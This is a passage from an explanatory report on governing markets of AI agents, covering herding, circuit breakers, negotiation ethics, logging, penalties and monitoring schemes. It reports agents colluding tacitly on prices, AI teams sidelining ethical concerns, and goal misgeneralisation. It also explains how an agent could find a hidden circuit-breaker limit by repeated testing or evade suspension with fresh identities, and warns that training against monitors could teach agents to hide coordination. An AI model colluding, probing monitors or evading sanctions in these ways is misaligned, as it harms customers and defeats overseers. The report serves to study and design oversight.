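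The counts changed the results for every model. The choices of the first 30 agents usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. Average recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as in a well-known experiment with people, and about four times as far when the list also ranked songs by popularity. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to music and the agents only read lyrics. The counts influenced reasoning models less than other models, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

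In another setting, language models followed the crowd less than people did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a task designed for finance professionals. Each participant had some private evidence and could see what others had chosen. The models followed their own evidence 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But models explicitly told to maximise profit began to follow others when doing so was profitable. A company's trading agent would probably have such instructions, so the results for unmodified models are only partly reassuring.

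### Does variety among models help?

If agents make independent mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel out in a big market. Hadfield and Koh warn that this fails when companies deploy copies of the same agent, because the copies err together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express the effect in a formula. They take the part of each agent's trade that the gap between the market price and the true value does not explain. If this part has variance *σ*² for a single agent and an average correlation of *ρ* between agents, the variance of the average over *N* agents is

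(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, which sets a floor on the variance. Across seven language models, Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. At those values, the variance for 100 agents would still be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if the agents were independent.

Buying from several vendors may not lower that floor much. Among the same seven models, the correlation rose with general capability, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, a modest provider effect could have gone undetected.

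Similar behaviour is not always harmful. When Ross and colleagues added language models to a simulated share market with accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely. Pricing got worse when all the agents read the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market containing only language models, this raised the average pricing error to between five and seven times its baseline. Agents that all rely on one price feed or news service therefore share a weakness, even if their models differ.

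Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that variety can even backfire. Seven devices with very small language models competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve fewer than about half of the devices, mixing models and letting them learn caused more overloads than a simpler design. Johnson therefore recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging points. But the identical agents in that comparison each tossed a weighted coin, with odds that matched the available capacity, instead of running a language model. Identical models that learned from experience did worst. The result is therefore better evidence for random timing than for using one model everywhere.

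The layout of a shared report can affect how agents behave. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), GPT agents synchronized when they read a numerical summary of the others' positions, but not when they read a histogram. When the incentive to align was stronger, Claude agents synchronized when they read the histogram but not when they read the summary. An operator that redesigns its price page may therefore change how its market moves, and would have to test the page with each model its customers use.

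### The Flash Crash of 2010

The Flash Crash of 2010 is an early example of instability in a system with automated agents. US shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes, though the loss was temporary. Hadfield and Koh write that trading algorithms probably made the crash worse. Market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy when others want to sell, were often automated by then. The automated ones could carry less risk than traditional market makers and did not absorb the wave of selling.

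*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) goes further and describes the algorithms as the trigger. The remedy depends on which description is right. If the algorithms started the crash, an operator should concentrate on how agents react to each other. If they amplified a large sale, it should also make sure that somebody in the market can afford to buy.

### Delays, rate limits and fees

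Reid and colleagues propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, to give companies and regulators time to respond. They cite a chapter by Hadfield and Koh for the idea, but the chapter discusses how fragile markets are and does not propose delays.

A delay can make the swing worse if it applies equally to everyone. In the supplier example with a tenth of customers moving, if each move takes effect one round late, the agents act on old prices and keep moving after the cheaper supplier has become the more expensive one. The swing doubles to about 10.5 percentage points. Random delays are more promising because they spread the moves out. Both kinds of delay make honest buyers wait longer, and a company with a failed server may not be able to wait.

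A rate limit caps how much agents can do in a given time. Allowing only a tenth of a supplier's customers to leave per round would produce the small swing in the table, but the other nine tenths would have to wait even when they could pay less elsewhere. If one supplier ever reached 90% of the market, its share would take six rounds to drop below half, and most of its customers would overpay in the meantime. Anyone who can register more agents can also easily evade a cap on each agent's actions.

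*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests tiny taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions, but acknowledges that these have downsides. A fee would discourage agents from sending thousands of trial offers. In the supplier example, a switching fee of $400 would keep everyone in place at any split between 45:55 and 55:45, because the saving would not exceed the fee. But it would not stop the rush from a 60:40 split, where the price difference is $800. A fee high enough to prevent that rush would also trap customers with a supplier that is simply worse.

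An operator can also give different agents different information. When Ezaki and colleagues warned only 5 of 20 agents and sent the rest yesterday's travel times, the average trip fell from 71 to 65 minutes. Warning all 20 raised it to 95. Varying the information takes no extra time, but customers may object if they learn that a marketplace does it deliberately.

### Circuit breakers and hidden triggers

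A circuit breaker intervenes in trading only when a system-wide measure, such as the number of customers switching per minute, passes a limit. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes responding in steps. The system might first raise fees or slow down a few very active agents, and stop all non-essential activity only in an emergency. People would then investigate before trading resumed.

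A pause stops losses from growing, but honest companies cannot buy or sell during it. It also doesn't make the agents less alike. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with plain travel times halfway through a run, at least 96% of the agents chose the emptier road the next day, which moved the jam there. Travel times improved only over the following days. A marketplace that reopens to everyone at once could trigger a similar rush, so readmitting agents in small groups would be better.

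Reid and colleagues write that participants must not know what triggers a circuit breaker, or their agents will game it. Tomašev and colleagues also want to withhold details of the monitoring from all agents. This secrecy makes sense because an agent that knows the limit is 100 orders a minute can place 99 without triggering the breaker.

An agent can discover a fixed limit by testing it. If the limit is a whole number from 1 to 128, seven tests are enough, since each one halves the range. Suspending the agent each time it trips the limit slows the search, unless someone can send a fresh copy under another name. A limit that changes at random is harder to find, though agents can still learn its usual range.

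Secrecy also hurts honest companies, because they cannot design their agents to stay within a limit they do not know, and they cannot easily challenge a mistaken suspension. It does not help against a stampede either, because those agents are not trying to evade anything. An operator could reasonably publish what it measures and the penalties, vary the exact threshold, and let an independent auditor inspect it.

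### Partly separate economies

Another approach is to assume that agent markets will sometimes crash and to limit the damage. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes "sandbox" economies in which agents trade among themselves. A sandbox is permeable if events inside it can affect the human economy. One way to make it less permeable is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. A collapse in the agents' prices would then not immediately drain companies' bank accounts.

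The boundary does not make the market inside it more stable, and it gets in the way of ordinary business. A buyer's agent can bargain in a special currency, but the supplier has to pay its staff in dollars and deliver the servers to a real building. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed economy would be useless. The currency exchange could also become a weak point, since in a crisis everyone would want to convert their money at the same time.

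Human approval of each transfer would protect the boundary only while people can keep up. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that agents could produce more requests than reviewers can handle. Building the boundary also poses a social dilemma, because each company gains speed and customers by connecting its agents directly to the ordinary economy, while everyone shares the risk of a crash that spreads. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless companies and governments coordinate to prevent it.

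## What should count as unethical conduct between agents, and who decides?

Suppose one sales agent proposes to another that both quote $18,000 for the same servers. This is ordinary teamwork if they work for two offices of one supplier, but if they work for rival suppliers it is price fixing, which competition law forbids in most countries. To tell these cases apart, a monitor needs information about whom the agents work for and who will pay the price, as well as the messages themselves. A marketplace therefore can't judge conduct by how much its agents cooperate.

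### Four tests that disagree

A marketplace could instead ask whether an agent deceived the other side, harmed anyone outside the deal, exploited a weaker agent, or broke something the companies had agreed. The tests often give different answers:

| Conduct | Deceives | Harms outsiders | Exploits a weaker agent | Breaks an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's agent says it cannot pay more than $17,500, though its limit is $20,000 | Yes | No | No | Only if the terms forbid it |
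| Rival suppliers agree on a minimum price and keep to it | No | Yes | No | No |
| One of those suppliers secretly undercuts the minimum | Yes | No, customers pay less | No | Yes, but an unlawful one |
| A skilled supplier's agent gets $19,900 from a poor bargainer with only true statements | No | No | Yes | No |
| The supplier delivers late but gives warning | No | No | No | Yes |

Harm to outsiders deserves the most weight because they had no chance to refuse the deal. If we only counted failed tests, the supplier that undercuts the cartel would be judged worse than the one that stays loyal to it, by two failures to one, even though undercutting leaves customers better off.

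The hardest case is the buyer's bluff about its limit, or reserve price. Like an invented quote, the bluff may only move money from the supplier to the buyer, or both companies may lose the sale. But experienced negotiators expect such bluffs and allow for them. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since the true limit exists only in a company's private instructions, which it can change at any time.

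Keeping a price limit secret is easier to defend than lying about it, because refusing to answer deceives nobody. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instructed buyers' agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary. A marketplace could allow silence, announce that stated price limits are only bargaining positions, and punish false claims about rival quotes, stock or delivery dates. A reviewer can check those claims, and companies need to rely on them.

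### When does good bargaining become exploitation?

Better models often get better terms. Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models bargain in every pairing over 50 real products, with five budgets for each product. OpenAI's o3 did best overall and the much older GPT-3.5 did worst. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Average discounts varied by 2.6 percentage points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by 14.9 points across sellers when it was the buyer. In Anthropic's office marketplace, Opus sold at an average price of $24.18 to the weaker Haiku and $18.63 to Opus.

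Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer that privately knew the demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller. Among models from the same provider, the stronger one usually got a larger share of the gains. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But capability predicted results poorly across providers. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other providers' models. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found that larger models bargained better within Google's Gemini series, but not consistently across all models.

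Agents may not benefit even from knowing what the other side values. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents this information. The agents understood it early on and often accommodated the other side's preferences, but they did not reliably ask for enough in return.

Using a stronger model should therefore not count as exploitation by itself. A contract that loses money for one side is a clearer warning sign. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group never. A company can protect itself with ordinary software that calculates its profit before its agent signs. That check would not catch a deal that is profitable but lopsided, and the side that gets less may not complain. Of the 28 people in Anthropic's experiment who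 had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. To find systematic disadvantage, a marketplace would have to compare prices across agents itself.

### Duties towards people in the group

An agent may also bargain or work with people. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe research in which software agents that accounted for people's altruism and selfishness negotiated better with them than agents that followed standard game theory. The same knowledge could help an agent take advantage of a generous person. Gal and Grosz therefore want developers to reveal any deceptive strategy, explain why they use it and describe possible safeguards. If an agent announces that it may bluff, it will gain less from bluffing, but the person can decide how far to rely on it.

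They also want developers to involve everyone an agent may affect, from the first design to the final tests. In a hospital, that includes patients as well as doctors and administrators. For the server purchase, it would include the technicians who install the machines.

Gal and Grosz also hold researchers, designers and developers all responsible for preventing the misuse of methods developed for other purposes. For example, researchers have developed messages that encourage volunteers on science projects to keep working. A ride-sharing company could use the same method to keep tired drivers on the road, where the consequences are far more serious. But Gal and Grosz leave the choice of ethical values to the societies that use the systems.

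### Who sets the standard?

Lawmakers and designers can set rules in advance. This suits a ban on price fixing, because the customers it protects are absent when suppliers' agents negotiate. Ghoroghi adapts a test from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock for deciding which rules should be hard to change. The test compares the worst harm that could come from letting the parties present amend a rule with the worst harm that could come from making it rigid. By this test, suppliers' agents should not be able to amend a ban on price fixing. Companies could set their own rule on bluffing, since they would bear most of the harm from a bad one.

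Nallur and Collier (2019) point out in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* that fixed rules would require designers to foresee every interaction between agents with different moral rules, and that designers may build in their own biases.

A platform can respond faster by changing its terms of service, but it has its own commercial interests. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) examines US websites whose terms ban automated access. Many of these bans target "bots" that copy data, but platforms can also use the bans to block an agent that acts for a paying customer, often in secret. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform.

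Pattison and colleagues propose three principles to limit platforms' power over agents. First, people should normally be able to have an agent do whatever they are entitled to do themselves. Second, platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should disclose their purpose and whom they act for. Third, any restriction should address a concrete harm and be no stricter than necessary. Under these principles, a marketplace could suspend an agent for inventing quotes but not for comparing prices. Pattison and colleagues argue explicitly from the consumer's side, and platforms would give more weight to their own costs and security.

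Agents could also negotiate their own code of conduct. Nallur and Collier propose a tournament in which agents play different games in turn, for example 100 rounds of one game and then 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent can simulate the consequences of its actions, recognise agents it has met before, and propose rules that others accept or reject. Agents that do well stay in the tournament, and the rules that a majority still follow at the end become the group's ethics. A company could run the tournament before it deploys its agents.

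Nallur and Collier report no results, and they acknowledge that agents may settle on a stable code that people find unacceptable. The vending-machine agents did this when they agreed on minimum prices. Nallur and Collier suggest making certain rules impossible to propose, but then someone has to choose the forbidden rules in advance.

### Letting affected people decide

Customers who would suffer from a price agreement need a way to object to it. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, design a mechanism that gives the people affected by an agent control over its computing power. A suitable case would be an agent that allocates electricity in a city. In each period, the mechanism works as follows:

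1. An outside body certifies the most computing power that the agent can safely have. The company that runs the agent deposits a bond.
2. People who benefit from the agent pay into one fund, and people it harms pay into another. They use a special currency that the agent cannot hold.
3. At the deadline, the mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each total.
4. The agent may run if its support reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. It needs a larger margin to start than to continue, so that small changes do not keep switching it on and off.
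5. More net support buys more computing power, up to the certified ceiling. The agent receives this budget as a signed licence, and its hardware stops it when the budget runs out or the licence expires.
6. Afterwards, the hardware reports which model ran and how much computing power it used. A separate process decides whether the agent did harm. If it did, the company's bond goes to the objectors it harmed.

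If the agent does not get permission, contributors get their money back, plus a bonus for having paid early.

Step 3 favours many small contributions over one large one. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters pay 4 each, for a total of 20, and one objector pays 36. The square root of each supporter's payment is 2, so their side scores (5 × 2)² = 100, while the objector scores 6² = 36. The supporters lead by 64, so the agent may run if the required margin is 64 or less.

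The same formula makes false identities valuable. If the objector paid 12 under each of three names, its score would rise from 36 to 108 and it would win. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system has already verified that each contributor is a different person. Somebody also has to decide who counts as affected before the mechanism can be used.

Chandra and colleagues prove that people harmed by an agent never gain by paying to support it. They also prove that people who benefit from the agent have no reason to oppose it, as long as their contribution and possible bonus together do not exceed what they gain from it. Their proof that the agent gets permission exactly when it has enough broad support relies on stronger assumptions, namely that everyone knows what the agent is worth to everyone else and that people coordinate on an efficient equilibrium. They have not tested the mechanism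 on people.

They also restrict its use to agents whose harm people can measure and reverse. Trading agents are a poor fit because they have no natural group of voters, so the mechanism would not govern the buyer's or supplier's agent. A member-owned commercial service fits better, but even there the mechanism covers only one agent at a time, and low turnout or unequal wealth can distort the vote.

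The most serious problem is that a capable agent may influence the people who vote on it. It could behave well only until it has built support, or falsely persuade people that it benefits them. Basing the bond on proven harm instead of public opinion reduces this danger, but Chandra and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

Companies also have little reason to give outsiders a way to stop their agents. Chandra and colleagues expect adoption mainly where a regulator requires it or where users own the service. They propose capping a company's liability at the amount of its bond as long as its agent stays within the approved limits. The cap would attract companies only if they would otherwise face serious liability.

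### Do groups of agents behave worse than single agents?

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks to test whether developers can assume that a team of copies will meet an ethical standard that one model meets. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote business proposals modelled on cases that US agencies had prosecuted or penalised, such as a bank seeking more profit from loans. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a treatment policy for intensive care. False articles attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the teams could raise their business scores by acting less ethically.

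With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals than a single agent but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics scores fell short of the single agent's by these amounts:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Intensive-care policy | 0.15 | 0.01 |

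Single agents refused unethical requests more often, but this difference explained only about 22% of the gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters who did not know which system wrote each proposal also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72.

The transcripts suggest why. Managers split the work into narrow tasks and left out the ethical constraints. When an agent raised concerns, others sometimes stopped emailing it. Reviewers approved work that conflicted with their own more careful designs.

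With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings but was unchanged in the third. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models. Both Claude models in the table are now several versions old. All the teams shared a goal, so the study does not show how rivals behave, but it does show that a model passing an ethics test by itself is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team.

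Discussion can also shift models' moral judgements. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion in pairs or groups of three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help more people, discussion multiplied the odds of a more accepting rating by about 1.8. All six models shifted this way, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect. Human groups also become more accepting, and some ethicists would welcome greater concern for the total good. The models rated hypothetical cases, so their actions might differ.

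Conformity can trap a larger group in a view that its members would not otherwise favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of agents a choice between two opinions. One agent at a time saw what all the others thought and chose again. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and found that the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

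½ × (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]).

Here *m* is the first opinion's share of the group minus the second's, *β* measures conformity, and *h* measures the model's own leaning. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, that chance drops to about 8%. The group then settles with about 94% holding the second opinion, even though its members lean toward the first.

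For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could produce such a trap. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group changed its view and kept the new one after the added agents left. Another group returned to its original view even after 225 such agents had joined and left. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that the effect of group size is not steady and varies between models, so a test on five agents may not predict what fifty will do.

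### The ethics of monitoring

Tests on groups of agents require records of what the agents told each other, and those records create risks. A full log of the server purchase could contain the buyer's $20,000 limit and the supplier's $16,000 cost. A marketplace operator that also sells servers could use the log to undercut the supplier. The messages may also mention people, such as a technician whose illness has delayed an installation. The companies can agree to logging when they join the marketplace, but the technician has not. A small supplier with nowhere else to sell also has little choice about agreeing.

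These risks are a reason to collect less. A marketplace could record offers and signed contracts but leave each agent's private reasoning with its own company. It should not rely instead on agents' own accounts of their conduct. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied paired decisions and found that agents' statements about who was responsible had little connection with how much they had compromised.

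Even a careful monitor will sometimes accuse honest companies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suppliers cheat, and a monitor catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will accuse about 60 suppliers, about 50 of them innocent, so immediate expulsion would mostly punish honest suppliers. Chandra and colleagues separate facts that hardware can confirm, such as which model ran, from judgements about harm, which the accused can challenge and appeal. They also prefer a pause and a review to an instant shutdown. Ghoroghi wants whoever blocks an agent's action to give reasons, hear appeals and correct mistakes.

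Whoever holds the logs can also release them selectively or hide entries about its own conduct. Companies can guard against this by keeping signed copies of their messages. The marketplace could encrypt the log so that opening it requires keys from both the operator and an independent auditor. Chandra and colleagues see the same problem in their computing licences, since whoever holds the signing key ultimately controls the agent. They suggest dividing the key among several representatives or giving it to a regulator or other trustee.

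### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

Selective disclosure lets a company prove one entry in a record and keep the others secret. For example, if an auditor has checked a supplier's costs, insurance and delivery history, the supplier can prove to a buyer that it has insurance without revealing the rest.

The auditor attaches a long random number to each fact and runs each pair through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The auditor signs the list of codes and gives the supplier the facts and random numbers. The supplier then shows the buyer the signed list, the insurance entry and the random number attached to it. The buyer recalculates the code and checks that it is on the list. Without the random numbers, the buyer could test every plausible cost, from $1 to $20,000, until one matched.

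This protects the supplier's costs, but the supplier still chooses what to show. It could prove nine punctual deliveries and hide ninety late ones, unless the marketplace requires a total signed by the auditor. The buyer also has to trust the auditor. If the supplier shows the same signed list to two buyers, the buyers can tell they are dealing with the same company, which matters if the supplier wanted to remain anonymous.

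Repeated zero-knowledge proofs can also reveal the limit they are meant to hide. If the supplier keeps demanding proof of whether the buyer could pay a particular amount, 12 answers are enough to find a limit between $16,000 and $20,000 to the nearest dollar. The buyer may refuse, but if most buyers comply, the supplier will take a refusal as a sign that the buyer has something to hide.

Selective disclosure is weakest against collusion. A supplier may prove that its logged messages contain no offer to fix prices, but its agents could have used another channel. Tacit collusion involves no messages, so to detect it a monitor has to compare suppliers' prices and costs, the figures they most want to keep secret.

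## Who can watch agents across organisations, and who can sanction them?

When pricing agents collude tacitly, nobody holds all the evidence. A supplier can read its own agent's reasoning but has little incentive to report an agent that raises its profits. The marketplace operator can see every supplier's prices but not why the agents chose them. A competition authority can demand both the reasoning and the price records, but usually only after customers have overpaid.

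### What each party can see, trace and stop

Under singular governance, one company can read every agent's log, withdraw permissions and shut agents down. But Reid and colleagues note that when a company stops a supervising agent, the sub-agents which that agent launched may keep running. They recommend passing the shutdown signal to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit. They also warn that people who face a constant stream of approval requests end up approving them by reflex. To test for this, a company can add known errors to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

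Under federated governance, the same powers are split between several parties. The last row of this table describes the usual powers of a competition authority, which vary by country:

| | Can see | Can trace | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployer** | Its own agent's instructions, reasoning and actions | Its own side of a deal | Its own agent |
| **Platform** | Offers and prices on the platform, and any records its terms require | Deals between members | A member's access, or all trading |
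| **Public authority** | Little until it investigates, then the records it can legally demand | Conduct across several platforms in its jurisdiction | Unlawful conduct, through orders and fines |

Reid and colleagues want platforms to require monitoring in their terms, since few companies would volunteer for it. In their example, a company must tell the marketplace and withdraw its agent if the agent's reasoning shows it matching rivals' price rises. If the company misses the signs, the marketplace can still notice the matching prices and suspend the agents. They also say developers should not train agents to score well with the monitor, since this could teach the agents to hide their coordination.

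In open environments, agents interact without a platform between them. A deployer can still control its own agent, but nobody can order all the others to stop. A public authority can act only against companies it can identify and reach. Several platforms could agree to halt trading together, but Reid and colleagues note that nobody has brought them together to do so. They add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt cost others money.

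### Why companies' logs do not join up

Suppose the buyer's agent changes the delivery date, the supplier's agent accepts, and the servers still arrive on the old date. The buyer's log shows that its agent sent the change, and the supplier's log shows that an account called "sales" received it. Three copies of the supplier's agent share that account, and one of them may have failed to tell the warehouse's agent. The buyer cannot inspect the supplier's systems to find out, and the supplier may not know either.

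A2A's task identifier can match the messages that passed between the companies, but not the steps each company's agents took internally. To connect those steps, Reid and colleagues propose identities that distinguish individual copies of an agent and can be traced to a principal, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each company on its own part of the record. Signing commits a company to one version of events, so the supplier cannot produce a more convenient one after a dispute begins, but it doesn't prove that the events happened.

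A complete record may still be hard to interpret. Tomašev and colleagues want logs to include prompts, tool calls and the state of the agent's surroundings, and they want software that reconstructs the chain of events. To protect its trade secrets, each company could store the detailed log itself and give the platform only a hash of it. If anyone edited the log, it would no longer match the hash. The company would disclose the contents to an investigator when something goes wrong.

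### Harms with no single cause

Even a perfect log would sometimes not show which agent caused a harm. Suppose a supplier's ordering system can handle 100 orders a minute, and 120 buyers' agents each place one order in the same minute. The system fails and the supplier loses $12,000. If any one agent had not ordered, the other 119 would still have overloaded the system. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that one can attribute such a harm only to the participating agents as a group.

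Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to corporate law, under which a court can hold a firm liable without first identifying the responsible employee. The comparison works for a team of agents that one company owns or that several companies run under a contract. It works less well for the 120 buyers, who have no common owner, no shared assets and no agreement with each other. A court could charge each buyer $100, but each could argue that its own order was ordinary.

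Some measures avoid the search for a culprit. Companies can agree in advance who answers for a system, for example by making the supplier responsible for its own capacity. Insurance can compensate the victim, and insurers can charge riskier agents more or refuse to cover them. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging agents, at the moment they act, for the burden they place on others. In their example, an agent that adds an entry to a shared database pays a high fee if 95% of the entry repeats what is already there, because redundant entries make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. A similar charge for ordering at busy times would have given the 120 agents a reason to spread out their orders.

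### How large does a penalty have to be?

A penalty deters a self-interested company only if

penalty × chance of detection > gain from the breach.

If a breach earns a supplier $10,000 and the marketplace has a 5% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $200,000 to deter the breach. With a 20% chance, anything above $50,000 is enough. Better detection is often more practical than bigger fines, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the supplier owns only $100,000, its expected loss at a 5% chance of detection is at most $5,000, half of what it gains. Bigger fines also do more damage when the monitor wrongly accuses a company.

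Raising the fine does not help if the supplier can abandon a penalised account and register again. If a new account costs $500 and the chance of a penalty is 5%, the supplier's expected loss is only $25. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability, which deter human employees, do not apply to agents with temporary identities. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require every agent to have a verified legal owner before entering the market, including agents created by other agents.

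### Who pays the monitor?

Checking costs money, and everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. In Ng and Shen's market, agents that could pay to punish a cheat mostly let others do so. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues designed a system in which agents check each other in return for tokens (*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, 2016). They assumed that fines might be impossible to collect, because an agent could leave and return under another name.

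In a marketplace using this system, an agent would pay one token to post a listing, and the token would go to another agent chosen at random. Agents that are short of tokens would volunteer to check the listing before it appears, and the system would pick one of them. If the checker finds that the listing breaks the rules, the system discards the listing and another randomly chosen agent pays the checker a reward. If the listing is fine, the checker gets nothing.

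First suppose that violations are accidental and occur in 20% of listings. The reward for finding one is then five tokens, so a checker earns an average of one token per check, enough to post one listing of its own. Agents only pass tokens to each other, so the total stays constant. If the total were too high, nobody would need to check listings, and if it were too low, nobody would have enough to post them. Alechina and colleagues proved that agents can settle into an equilibrium in which they check every listing and catch every violation.

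Monitoring cannot eliminate deliberate rule-breaking, because a small number of violations has to remain to give agents a reason to look for them. If checkers caught every false listing, nobody would post one. The checkers would then have nothing to find and would only pretend to check, which would make false listings profitable again.

That number can be as small as the designer likes. Suppose the designer tolerates a 1% rate of false listings, and a false listing that gets through is worth 1.5 to the supplier, compared with 1 for an honest one. The reward for finding a false listing is now 100 tokens, and the system has one third of listings checked. A false listing gets through two thirds of the time, so it is worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 on average, the same as an honest one. If false listings rise to 2%, the system has two thirds of listings checked, and a false listing is worth only 0.5 on average.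 If they fall below 1%, it has fewer than a third checked.

New agents start with no tokens, so a supplier gains nothing by leaving and rejoining. The system picks checkers and payers at random, so Alechina and colleagues do not expect two partners to profit from posting false listings for each other to find. In their simulations, the distribution of tokens stayed stable with as few as 1,000 agents.

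The scheme also has an equilibrium in which nobody checks anything, so the designer has to announce the better equilibrium and get enough agents to follow it. Checkers must also be able to establish objectively whether a listing breaks the rules, with evidence that others can verify almost instantly. The scheme therefore suits listings with a missing unit or a copied photograph, but not tacit collusion, where no single price breaks a rule.

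### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

Communities dealt with this problem long before software existed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. Three of the conditions she found in the systems that lasted concern enforcement. The community had clear limits on who could use the resource and how much they could take. The people who watched for breaches were users or answered to the users. Sanctions were graduated, so they started small and grew with the seriousness and frequency of the offence.

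Monitoring in these communities often took little effort because the users had their own reasons to watch. Where farmers take turns to draw water from a canal, the farmer next in line will notice if the previous one takes too long. A shared computing cluster could work the same way if each agent could see when the one before it overran its slot.

Limits are harder to enforce among software agents. If a company could register a second agent in the GovSim fishery, it could get around a limit of 10 tons per agent by catching another 10. Graduated sanctions also depend on the offender staying. A small first penalty makes sense for a farmer who made a mistake and will use the canal for decades, but it does not deter a supplier that cheats only once, on a huge order. A marketplace could reserve warnings for small breaches and base the first penalty on the sum at stake.

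For open environments, Reid and colleagues draw on Ostrom's later work on polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain. Agents that choose to follow common standards could find and check each other through shared registries. This would protect participants from outsiders but give them no way to sanction them, and the agents that most need watching have the least reason to join.

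### Govern the institution or train the agent?

*Institutional AI*, a framework paper from January 2026, argues that training each agent to behave well will not be enough without enforcement, however difficult enforcement is, for three reasons. First, a model can learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and ignored it. Second, a capable model may disregard its instructions when they get in the way of its goal. Third, agents that each do exactly what their principals want can still collude.

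The third reason is the most relevant to mixed-goal systems, because it applies even if training succeeds. The pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues support it, since their agents kept prices high while following an ordinary instruction to pursue profit. The framework paper therefore proposes changing the rewards and penalties the agents face until following the rules is the most profitable choice.

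In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from a network of specialised agents, in which case no single developer could test the whole system before release. They propose four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. They also argue that regulators can observe dealings between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one very capable model.

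### Sanctions in a simulated market

A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, tests whether enforced rules reduce collusion. Two firms run by language models each decide how much of two products to make, and a larger total lowers the price. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival can.

The set-up follows an earlier experiment, in which each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity, and a unit cost one firm 40 and the other 50. Firms that compete in both products sell at about 63 and earn about 1,444 each per round. If they divide the market, with each firm making only the product that costs it less, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800, about 356 more per round.

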